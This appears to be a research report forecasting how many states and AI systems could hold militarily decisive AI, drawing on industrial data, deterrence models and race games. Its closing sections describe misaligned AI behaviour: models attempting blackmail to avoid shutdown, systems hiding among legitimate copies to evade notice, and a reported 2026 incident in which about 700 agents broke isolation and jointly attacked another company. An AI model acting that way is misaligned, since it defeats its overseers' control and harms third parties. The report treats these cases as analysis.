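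The smaller actor could catch up on tasks where extra computing stops helping. Suppose a task gains nothing beyond 100 times the usual compute, and the leader already has enough chips to supply that much. If the number of chips needed falls fivefold a year, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's chips could also reach that limit in just under three years. That is slower than the critics expect, and the smaller actor would never catch up on a task with no such limit. Weapons research may be one, since finishing a design usually leads to the next problem.

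## Factories, energy and armed forces

A state with enough chips to design a better missile still has to build thousands of missiles. That takes factories, electricity, explosives, trained crews and officers willing to change how they fight, and AI does not supply any of these immediately. If they stay scarce, forecasters who look only at models and chips will overestimate how many actors will hold decisive capability. If advanced AI can build factories and robots quickly, a country with little industry today could become a serious military power within a decade or two.

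### Who has the industry

The table compares the two leading AI powers with the European Union, Russia and South Korea. The figures are for 2024 and are rounded from data on manufacturing (World Bank), electricity (Ember) and ships (UNCTAD, the UN trade body).

| | Manufacturing (value added) | Electricity generation | Share of new merchant ships, by tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $4.7 trillion | 10,000 TWh | Over half |
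| United States | $2.9 trillion | 4,400 TWh | About 0.1% |
| European Union | $2.7 trillion | 2,700 TWh | A few percent |
| South Korea | $0.4 trillion | 600 TWh | Over a quarter |
| Russia | $0.3 trillion | 1,200 TWh | Under 1% |

China leads in every column, and the dollar figures probably understate its lead, because steel and machinery cost less there. Merchant ships are only a rough guide to naval strength, since American yards build nuclear submarines and large aircraft carriers that few other countries can build. But in a long war a navy has to repair and replace its ships, and a country with large civilian yards has more docks and welders for that work.

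Civilian industry helps an army only after a government has converted it to military production. South Korea manufactures more than Russia by value, yet Russia makes far more artillery ammunition because it kept many Soviet arms plants and moved its economy onto a war footing after 2022.

Countries rank differently in drone production. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukrainian officials said Ukraine made about 2.2 million. Both governments had reason to exaggerate, and most of these drones were small and cheap. Common estimates put American production of military drones below 100,000 a year at the time. China publishes no military total, but the Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's commercial drones, so China could probably outproduce everyone else.

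Electricity limits building an arsenal more than running AI. A one-gigawatt data centre working all year uses about 9 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 percent of South Korea's generation, while South Korean industry uses about half of that generation.

### What research on military innovation predicts

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, an actor needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. In what he calls adoption-capacity theory, the number of actors that adopt an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires.

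Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers instead. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but need little reorganisation, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A state can pay for them gradually, and even a crude bomb changes how other states treat it. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose an alliance with the United States instead, so the number able to build them was much higher than the number that did. Similarly, the number of actors able to build militarily decisive AI could be much higher than the number that do.

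Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to adopt. The Provisional IRA, with its old habits and many layers of command, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object to Horowitz's use of a group's age to measure its flexibility and argue that size would be a better measure. The choice of measure affects which armed groups a forecaster should expect to adopt AI early, because older groups are not always larger.

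Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He argues that if military AI grows out of commercial AI, it will spread quickly, because companies everywhere have reason to copy it. Countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could then lead or follow closely. If the most important military uses have no commercial equivalent, he argues, competition will stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia.

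Capable AI models are commercial products and have spread quickly. But software that coordinates aircraft, ships and missiles at machine speed has to connect to secret weapons systems and withstand jamming and hacking, and shops and factories have no need for such software. So far more armed forces will probably have a good model than will be able to run a battle with one.

Even a rich military can fail to reorganise around a new technology. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and at first used carriers mostly to spot targets for battleships. The United States and Japan saw that carriers could attack on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed. Horowitz sees a similar risk for the US Navy, which declined to fund an armed drone based on its X-47B prototype and instead bought a refuelling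 drone to support crewed jets. A similar mistake by a leading state could change which states are ahead without changing how many there are.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli expect fewer holders. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, they argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite large-scale espionage and far better access to foreign technology.

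In an interview, Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, the brothers explained why stolen designs are not enough to build a modern weapon. Such a weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or too much chloroform in the water that rinses a weld, can destroy it. Even a perfect part can corrode because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs leave out much of what engineers know from experience, and that knowledge is spread across thousands of people who lose it if they stop using it. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the decade before the interview, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

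Chinese J-20 fighters have since flown with Chinese engines, so the barrier delayed China by decades but did not stop it. AI might shorten such delays by helping engineers diagnose failures. It would help less with knowledge that nobody has written down, since models learn mostly from text and data. The Gillis argue that only the United States and China are likely to build a full set of the most complex weapons in the next decade, and that everyone else will buy them or do without.

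Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or machine tools, through many industries than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers, used machine tools more widely, and overtook Britain. The number of countries with strong AI capability would then depend on how many have enough engineers to use AI throughout their economies. That could include several that will never train a frontier model.

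Pruet and colleagues also find that general advances and economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. European middle powers, India, Japan and South Korea hope using AI widely will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal warns, however, that they might never catch up if AI systems learn to improve themselves quickly. Ding's cases played out over decades, so his theory is more useful for forecasting 2050 than 2035.

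### Whether AI could build the industry

The strongest challenge to all three theories is that AI might remove the shortages they rely on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes artificial general intelligence that costs no more than human workers. It argues that this AI could also control robots, so a country could manufacture its own workers. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous operation.

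Today, building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robots, an economy could put most of its output into growth. If $1 million of machines can make $800,000 of new machines a year, and $100,000 of machines wear out, the stock grows at 70 percent a year. It doubles in about a year if new machines start work immediately.

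Binder does the same calculation for 402 American industries, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it holds. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself, which is about one doubling a year with no new technology. In his fuller account, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, factories running at the pace of a national emergency double in just under 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy doubles in just over two years at today's working hours. Reinvesting only half of output would lengthen the one-year doubling time to 20 months.

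These speeds apply to an economy already full of automated heavy industry. Binder expects the build-up to be much slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. He estimates that overall production would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. China's manufacturing is about 1.6 times as large as America's, so at that rate the United States would need a head start of a little over eight months to match China's output. Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months. The necessary head start would be much longer during the slower build-up. On Binder's schedule for electricity, the United States would take more than four years just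 to reach the amount China generated in 2024. An American lead in AI would therefore have to last for years to overcome China's industrial lead, unless American allies made up much of the difference.

A small country would need an even longer lead. Binder thinks that a state with few people and an automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous state without one. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years and nobody attacked or embargoed it. China manufactures nearly 12 times as much as South Korea, so South Korea's output would have to double every year for about three and a half years to catch up, even if China's did not grow. Few governments would watch this happen for that long without automating their own factories.

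If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if growth itself sped up as an economy got larger. A simple version is:

growth rate = *k* × output

Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, with the same constant for both. A country that starts with one and a half times another's output will then have twice as much once its own output has doubled, and six times as much once its output has grown tenfold. Eventually it will produce nearly all of their combined output.

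Countries can trade, however, so Forethought concludes that a single country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Otherwise the others could combine and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to the rest of the world would bring the US share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

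The main objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Forethought also expects American AI to be most valuable where the factories already are, so it might direct workers in Germany to build robots there. In that case the industrial explosion would increase the number of military powers, or at least preserve the existing ones. Forethought, which calls its conclusions tentative, thinks one country would outgrow the rest only if it deliberately tried to prevent copying.

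Critics of the growth estimates name several other bottlenecks:

- **Chips:** Commenters on Binder's calculation doubt that advanced chip production could double every year, because it depends on very complex machines with long delivery times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but he admits that he has not investigated the question in detail.
- **Tasks that robots cannot do:** If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that output could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs.
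- **Oil:** Building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearer two years.
- **Precedent:** No country at the technological frontier has grown by 30 percent a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* considers this objection and the one about unautomated tasks, and finds such growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

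The best criticism of Binder's work, made in a repost of his podcast interview (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), is that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. His tables can show that there are enough machines and minerals, but not when robots will be able to wire a missile or whether voters will allow the factories. Binder thinks current AI systems are not close to the kind his argument assumes. For a count of actors in the early 2030s, today's industrial ranking is the safer guide. For the 2040s, the forecaster has to estimate how likely full automation is, and most of the difference between forecasts could come from that estimate.

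### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine has far less industry than Russia, and Russian missiles have widened the gap. In spring 2024 they knocked out about nine gigawatts of Ukrainian generating capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. Yet Ukraine made more drones that year than Russia claimed to have made. Its sea drones and missiles also forced much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet to leave Crimea, even though Ukraine had almost no navy.

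This fits poorly with what the Gillis have said about drones. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power, because few countries had the communications, experience and other advanced platforms to use them. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", and that basic countermeasures greatly limited what drones could do.

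The Gillis were right that countermeasures work, as Ukraine has lost enormous numbers of drones to Russian jamming. But a drone that costs a few hundred dollars doesn't have to survive often. Ukrainian units replaced their losses, changed radio frequencies and flew some drones on long fibre-optic cables that nobody can jam. Looking back over ten years, Kreuzer finds in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* that large strategic drones have spread little, while small tactical ones have spread widely. The Gillis' reasoning holds for an aircraft like the American Reaper, with its satellite links and distant pilots, but not for a quadcopter carrying a grenade.

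Horowitz's theory better explains the adoption of small drones in the war in Ukraine. The drones cost little, and Ukraine's army, with its survival at stake, reorganised quickly. Volunteers and individual units bought and modified their own drones, and in 2024 the government made unmanned systems a separate branch of the armed forces. Russia copied many of the methods within months, as the theory would predict for a cheap technology made from commercial parts.

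Mass production still mattered in the war in Ukraine. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery shells a month, nearly three times as many as the United States and Europe could supply to Ukraine. Ukrainian gunners were rationing their shells. Ukraine held most of its territory but had not expelled the Russian army by the end of 2025. It depended on allied money, intelligence and air defence, so it is a poor example of what a small state can do alone.

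It is unclear from this evidence whether Binder's estimates are right. Ukraine went from making very few drones to making millions in about three years, many times faster than one doubling a year. But it mostly assembled imported motors, batteries and electronics, many of them Chinese, in small workshops. Nobody increased shell production that fast, even with high prices and urgent demand, because shells need explosives plants and heavy presses. Robots would remove the shortage of workers, but an army would still have to wait for the plants to be built.

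### Which holders could turn AI into victory

The number of states with militarily decisive AI capability depends on what counts as defeating a major power. If stopping its invasion is enough, middle powers with good engineers and many cheap drones could qualify. Ukraine came close with outside help, and South Korea, Japan, Poland and Turkey might do as well or better against a conventional attack. By this definition, ten or more states could plausibly hold decisive AI capability by 2035. If defeat means destroying a major power's forces away from home, it takes far more ships, aircraft, fuel and ammunition, and only the United States and China clearly have the industry to supply them.

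Russia has arms plants, nuclear weapons and an army with recent combat experience, but its civilian industry is small and it would have few chips for running AI. It could use AI to beat a weaker neighbour, though probably not NATO. The European Union's industry is nearly as large as America's, but its members' armed forces answer to 27 governments, so it would count as one actor only if those governments fought together.

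Industrial capacity rules out the most actors under the second meaning of decisive, being able to disarm a nuclear power, because an attacker would have to produce sensors and interceptors faster than the target could produce decoys and more missiles. So at most the United States and China could do this in the next decade. An industrial explosion could make disarming a target cheaper, but it would also make decoys cheaper for any target that had automated its own factories.

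For mass destruction, the third meaning, industrial requirements rule out few actors, because neither a cyber campaign nor a biological weapon needs heavy industry. Industry would limit a small group mainly if it wanted to kill on that scale with drones. Ukraine's workshops made enough drones to hold a front line, but the government paid for the parts and the army launched them.

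## Whether the first holder can stop others from following

Chips, factories and armed forces determine who could follow a leader if nobody interfered. But the leader might use its capability to stop the others, and rivals might attack the leader's project before it is finished. The number of holders depends partly on what governments decide, so forecasters can't predict it just by extrapolating how fast AI spreads.

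The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet test of 1949. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and nine states now have nuclear weapons.

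### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have modelled a contest between two AI systems that plan, seek power and act by themselves. The first tries to disempower the second before the second can defend itself. The model uses four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time:** how long an AI takes, once it exists, to start acting on its own goals and become able to attack or defend.
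- **Lag time:** how long after the first AI's takeoff begins the second one's begins.
- **Attack time:** how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended opponent.
- **Defence time:** how long an AI needs after takeoff to build a defence that works.

The first AI finishes its attack after takeoff time plus attack time. The second finishes its defence after lag time, takeoff time and defence time. One actor is left if the attack comes first:

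takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it drops out:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes three, and the lag is five. The attack is ready six months after the end of the first AI's takeoff and the defence is ready after eight, so one actor is left. If the lag is one month, the defence is ready after four months and several actors are left.

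Takeoff time can be ignored only if it is the same for the leader and the follower. In the first case, suppose the leader's takeoff lasts 12 months and the follower needs only nine because it can copy the leader. The leader's attack is then ready after 18 months and the follower's defence after 17, so both survive.

The same arithmetic applies to the six actors in the earlier example, whose lags were 0, 2, 6, 12, 18 and 30 months. If an attack takes six months and a defence takes three, only the follower two months behind can defend itself in time, which leaves two actors. If attacking five opponents at once takes 12 months, the follower six months behind also survives.

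Nobody knows what the lag, attack and defence times will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put probabilities on them. The attack always succeeds if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent. If the lag is about 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence three, each give or take a few, the chance is only about 0.3 percent.

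Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had cyber conflict in mind, where a seven-month lag like China's could be fatal. Disarming a nuclear power takes much longer. If the United States needed five years to build the sensors and interceptors, and China started seven months later but needed only a year to add decoys and jamming, China would be ready more than three years before the United States.

### What the model assumes

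The simple model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in later versions and discuss the rest more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The first AI can only attack and the second can only defend | Little, because the second AI's own attack would succeed only if lag plus attack time were shorter than the first one's defence time |
| Each acts as soon as it can | An attacker may hold back if failure would cost too much |
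| Each knows which of them came first | Defending becomes more attractive, since either could be the one about to lose |
| There are only two | A single winner is less likely, because it has to defeat everyone |
| An attack succeeds exactly when the defence isn't ready | Success becomes a matter of probability, and takeoff time can matter again |
| There is only one round | They leave this to future work |
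| Neither knows the other's choice in advance | The leader has to consider whether attacking would prompt a defence |
| They cannot bargain | Gains from trade could leave both standing |

Without the second assumption, an AI attacks if

*p* × value of winning + (1 − *p*) × value of failing > value of not attacking

where *p* is the chance of success. Suppose winning is worth 100, leaving the rival alone 60, and failing 0. The AI attacks if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If failure brings nuclear retaliation, worth −1,000, it needs a chance above 96 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attacks almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Between nuclear states the penalty is enormous, so their reasoning predicts restraint there unless the leader is nearly certain to win.

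They leave out bargaining because the weaker side has little reason to make concessions if the leader can still attack afterwards. One commenter on a draft thought AI systems might be able to make agreements that they would be unable to break. Several systems would then act as one, so counting them separately would give too high a number.

Scarce resources can also change who wins. In one example from the model, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the defender starts 51 days late, so the attacker wins by a day. If scarcity makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready on day 126, so the defender wins. American chip controls, by contrast, slow the followers but not the leader, so in this model they make a single winner more likely.

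### Whether several holders would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values and one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive instead, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might also bargain with the rest, as small states do in alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that long wars among AI systems could kill human bystanders, and that a single winner might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

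The commenter replied that one friendly AI among ten is an unlikely outcome, because methods for making AI safe will probably work for nearly everyone or nearly no one. If ten AI systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of being friendly, the probability of at least one friendly AI would be 65 percent. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be 10 percent, the same as with a single AI. The commenter also expected more realistic models to favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in more ways than a single attack. The first objection seems right for developers who copy one another's methods, but less so for developers who work separately.

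Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that more AI projects would shorten lags but also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems.

### Whether a leader would use its lead

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts a race between superpowers if they do not coordinate. Like the dominance doctrine, it forecasts that a lead will compound once AI does most AI research. If the countries behind can see this coming, they are likely to strike first. Otherwise the leader either loses control of its AI or wins. Middle powers can hope that an ally wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", but they would then have no recourse against that ally. According to the paper, the future is much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI automates research.

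The prediction assumes that the lead compounds faster than followers can copy it. So far, open models have stayed within months of the frontier. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), calls this a "rubber-band dynamic" and predicts that its future will depend on whether leading companies can protect their models from cheaper imitation.

The United States has used chip controls and the June 2026 order to hold others back, but these measures fall far short of attacking them. Some developers have also delayed their own releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. These delays slowed other people's access, but the developers' own research could continue.

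A leader could also try to convince rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could ease rivals' fear of "trampling", an attack on their country's survival. Its suggestions include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how a model should behave, and hardware that keeps AI from gaining certain capabilities. It treats whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible as deeply uncertain, but expects the fear of one to affect governments anyway. The hardware measures look more promising than written rules, which would reassure a rival only if it could check them and trust the next president to keep them.

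### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) think a rival would act before the leader finished building superintelligence. If the leader built it and kept control, the rival would be at the leader's mercy, and if the leader lost control, everyone would be in danger. They think the rival therefore has reason to sabotage the project either way, and that a state that expects sabotage will not try for a monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

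Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage, then steal weights or secretly degrade training runs, much as Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. Training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so the victim might not notice the interference. The state could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

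To stop sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject an American project to win a monopoly, since China could see it by satellite and would respond.

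In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, sabotaging the leader shortens the lag. In the first case above, setting the leader back by a little more than two months would save the follower, unless the leader sabotaged the follower too.

One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that sabotage has to come before the lead is decisive, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. A government would have to risk a conflict on the basis of an intelligence estimate that the leader has every reason to distort. AI progress also comes in small steps, none of which looks like the moment to act. If the threat of sabotage already existed in 2025, it has not visibly stopped American companies from releasing a series of stronger models since then. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that none of those models was a bid for monopoly.

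If the threat of sabotage works, nobody gets a decisive strategic advantage, but several states could still have militarily decisive capability. A saboteur would not need a frontier model. Russia, for example, has few AI chips but good hackers, so it might help prevent a monopoly without having militarily decisive AI itself.

### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American race to superintelligence. The case assumes that the first state to build it gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. On these assumptions, racing invites attack from any nuclear-armed rival that foresees the outcome. The AI would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and progress fast enough to give a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control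 it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end American democracy.

A state could race without a serious risk of war if its rivals had not realised what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work for a project this large. Its rivals might also hold off from attacking if they thought they could win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Preventing theft does not remove the danger of war, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing has more reason to attack.

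Katzke and Futerman model the choice to race or hold back as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be above 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So the conclusion depends on how bad winning alone would be, and a government confident of controlling its AI may not think it bad.

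Fear of the rival can also lead to a race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

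*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that pausing can be in a state's own interest if losing control would be costly enough. It assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. In a simplified version where superintelligence guarantees victory unless catastrophe occurs, pausing is better once catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. At a 5 percent risk, roughly the median forecast for human extinction, the threshold rises to 19 times. Governments that accept the same model could therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

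These arguments matter less if AI's military advantages come gradually. Katzke and Futerman think rivals could then keep up, so nobody would need to race. But governments may race because they mistakenly believe otherwise, and Amadori and colleagues expect some to treat AI as a winner-take-all contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions.

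### What happened in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to develop "radically transformative AI". The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

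In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, which the facilitators call "winners take all" rather than "winner takes all". Theft may be part of the reason, since stealing model weights or training secrets was among the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down, but trust was hard to establish and deception was common.

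The games are better evidence of how people respond to a race than of how many actors will gain decisive capability. The paper relies on the facilitators' recollections and says "often" without giving a number. The designers also chose the rules and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The average game covered years of development in under five hours, so a lag of a few months could easily have been too short to show up in play.

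The games support Katzke and Futerman's claim that runners-up attack, but Katzke and Futerman already cite the games as evidence for it, so forecasters should not count the two as separate evidence.

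## Counting misaligned AI systems and their copies

The Lag-Attack-Defense model treats each AI system as one contestant, but a developer can run many copies of the same model at once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of copies. Before adding AI systems to a count of states, a forecaster has to decide whether a million copies are a million actors, one, or some number in between.

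Most copies of an AI model are not separate actors. A copy that follows a defence ministry's instructions is part of the ministry's capability, as a tank is. The copies that matter for this count are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users did not give them.

### What an AI system would need to be an actor

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems already make their own decisions. A person sets a task, and the system works out the steps, many of which nobody reviews. Its goals come from its training, instructions and stored memories, and no human controls all of these. Making decisions may be enough for the paper's purpose, which is to work out whom the law should hold responsible for harm, but it isn't enough to count a system as a separate military power. A lieutenant also makes decisions that nobody reviews, but he can't fight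 for long once his army stops supplying him. An AI system is a separate actor only if it could keep pursuing its goals after the people who run its hardware tried to stop it, much as an independent state could keep using its AI after a supplier objected.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that highly capable AI agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans, because power helps with most objectives. Arbel and colleagues make the same argument about resources. Almost any goal requires money and energy, and an AI needs computing power to run.

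**Computing power and money.** To run outside its developer's control, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need its weights and at least five of the newest chips. Cloud companies rent out far more chips than that, but somebody would have to pay for them. A misaligned system could instead hide among the copies doing ordinary work in its developer's data centre. The developer would then pay for its chips and electricity, but the system would last only until somebody noticed it.

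Evaluations suggest that the best models could manage parts of this. The strongest closed models usually succeeded in the simulated attacks on an undefended company network. Arbel and colleagues cite systems that completed programming jobs that take an expert nearly five hours, and newer models can do longer ones. A model might therefore be able to earn money, but running a business that nobody shuts down would take much more than the ability to do paid work.

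Arbel and colleagues also cite Anthropic experiments in which models, under some conditions, attempted blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. To avoid shutdown by a determined owner, a model would probably need copies in several places, or people who depended on it too much to switch it off.

An AI system with all of this would still need to do damage on the scale of a lost war. At the ten agents per chip assumed earlier, 1,000 copies need only 100 chips. That many copies could carry out individual hacking operations, but a campaign against a whole country would be very slow. To defeat a major power's armed forces, the copies would need factories and weapons, and the easiest way to get those might be to take over an existing army's systems. So a misaligned AI is more likely to be militarily decisive in the second sense, causing comparable destruction, than in the first.

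### Four ways to count copies

Arbel and colleagues begin with an imaginary household whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The user accepts, and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. It's hard to say whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or 18, and harder to say which is responsible.

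The same difficulty arises when counting actors with militarily decisive AI. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its model. Half of them start cooperating with 500 copies of a rival company's model, against both companies' wishes, while the other 500 keep doing what their users ask.

| Rule | Actors in this case | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Count each running copy | 1,500, or 1,000 without the obedient copies | The number changes whenever somebody starts or stops a copy |
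| Count each model | 2 | Obedient and disobedient copies of one model count together |
| Count each developer | 2 | It has the same problem, and also merges a company's different models |
| Count each group that acts together | 1 | Someone has to find out who is cooperating with whom |

If each running copy counted as an actor, a developer could add a thousand actors within hours by renting more chips. Counting each model as one actor fails for open-weight releases, because two armies at war with each other would count as one actor if both ran downloaded copies of Kimi K3. If developers were counted instead, the two armies would still count as one actor, and that actor would be a Chinese company that might have nothing to do with the war.

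The group rule is the best one because forecasters already use it for people. They don't count the US Army's hundreds of thousands of soldiers separately. In the example, the 1,000 cooperating copies are one actor if they can survive without the two companies, and the 500 obedient copies belong to whoever gives them orders. If the obedient copies also rebelled, but for a different goal, they would be a second group.

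It is hard to decide what counts as AI systems acting together. Exchanging information is weak evidence, since rivals do that too. Better evidence is that members of a group pool their computing power, or that some accept a loss because the group has decided on it. Arbel and colleagues propose making such groups easier to identify through a legal device called an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its actions would be valid only with a secure digital certificate. The AI systems running it would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since a system with other goals could cause them to lose the company's money and computing power. Badly run A-corps would go broke, and over time each surviving one should come to behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

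This could work for AI systems that trade openly, but a group planning an attack would have no reason to register, and the sorting might take too long in a crisis. Even without the law, a forecaster could use the underlying idea that control over resources marks the boundary of a group, and ask who decides which copies get the chips.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack, which nobody had ordered, on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the records with OpenAI's permission. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

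There were 700 attackers if we count running copies, two if we count models, and one if we count developers. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The group rule also gives a count of one, and the evidence for a group is fairly strong. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined it. Agents divided up the work and passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. The investigators did not notice agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn something, though many of these volunteers believed they had already failed and so had little to lose.

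The group was also loosely organised. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but no agent commanded the others. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. At most about 6 percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever joined the exchange, and a count by model would have included all the others.

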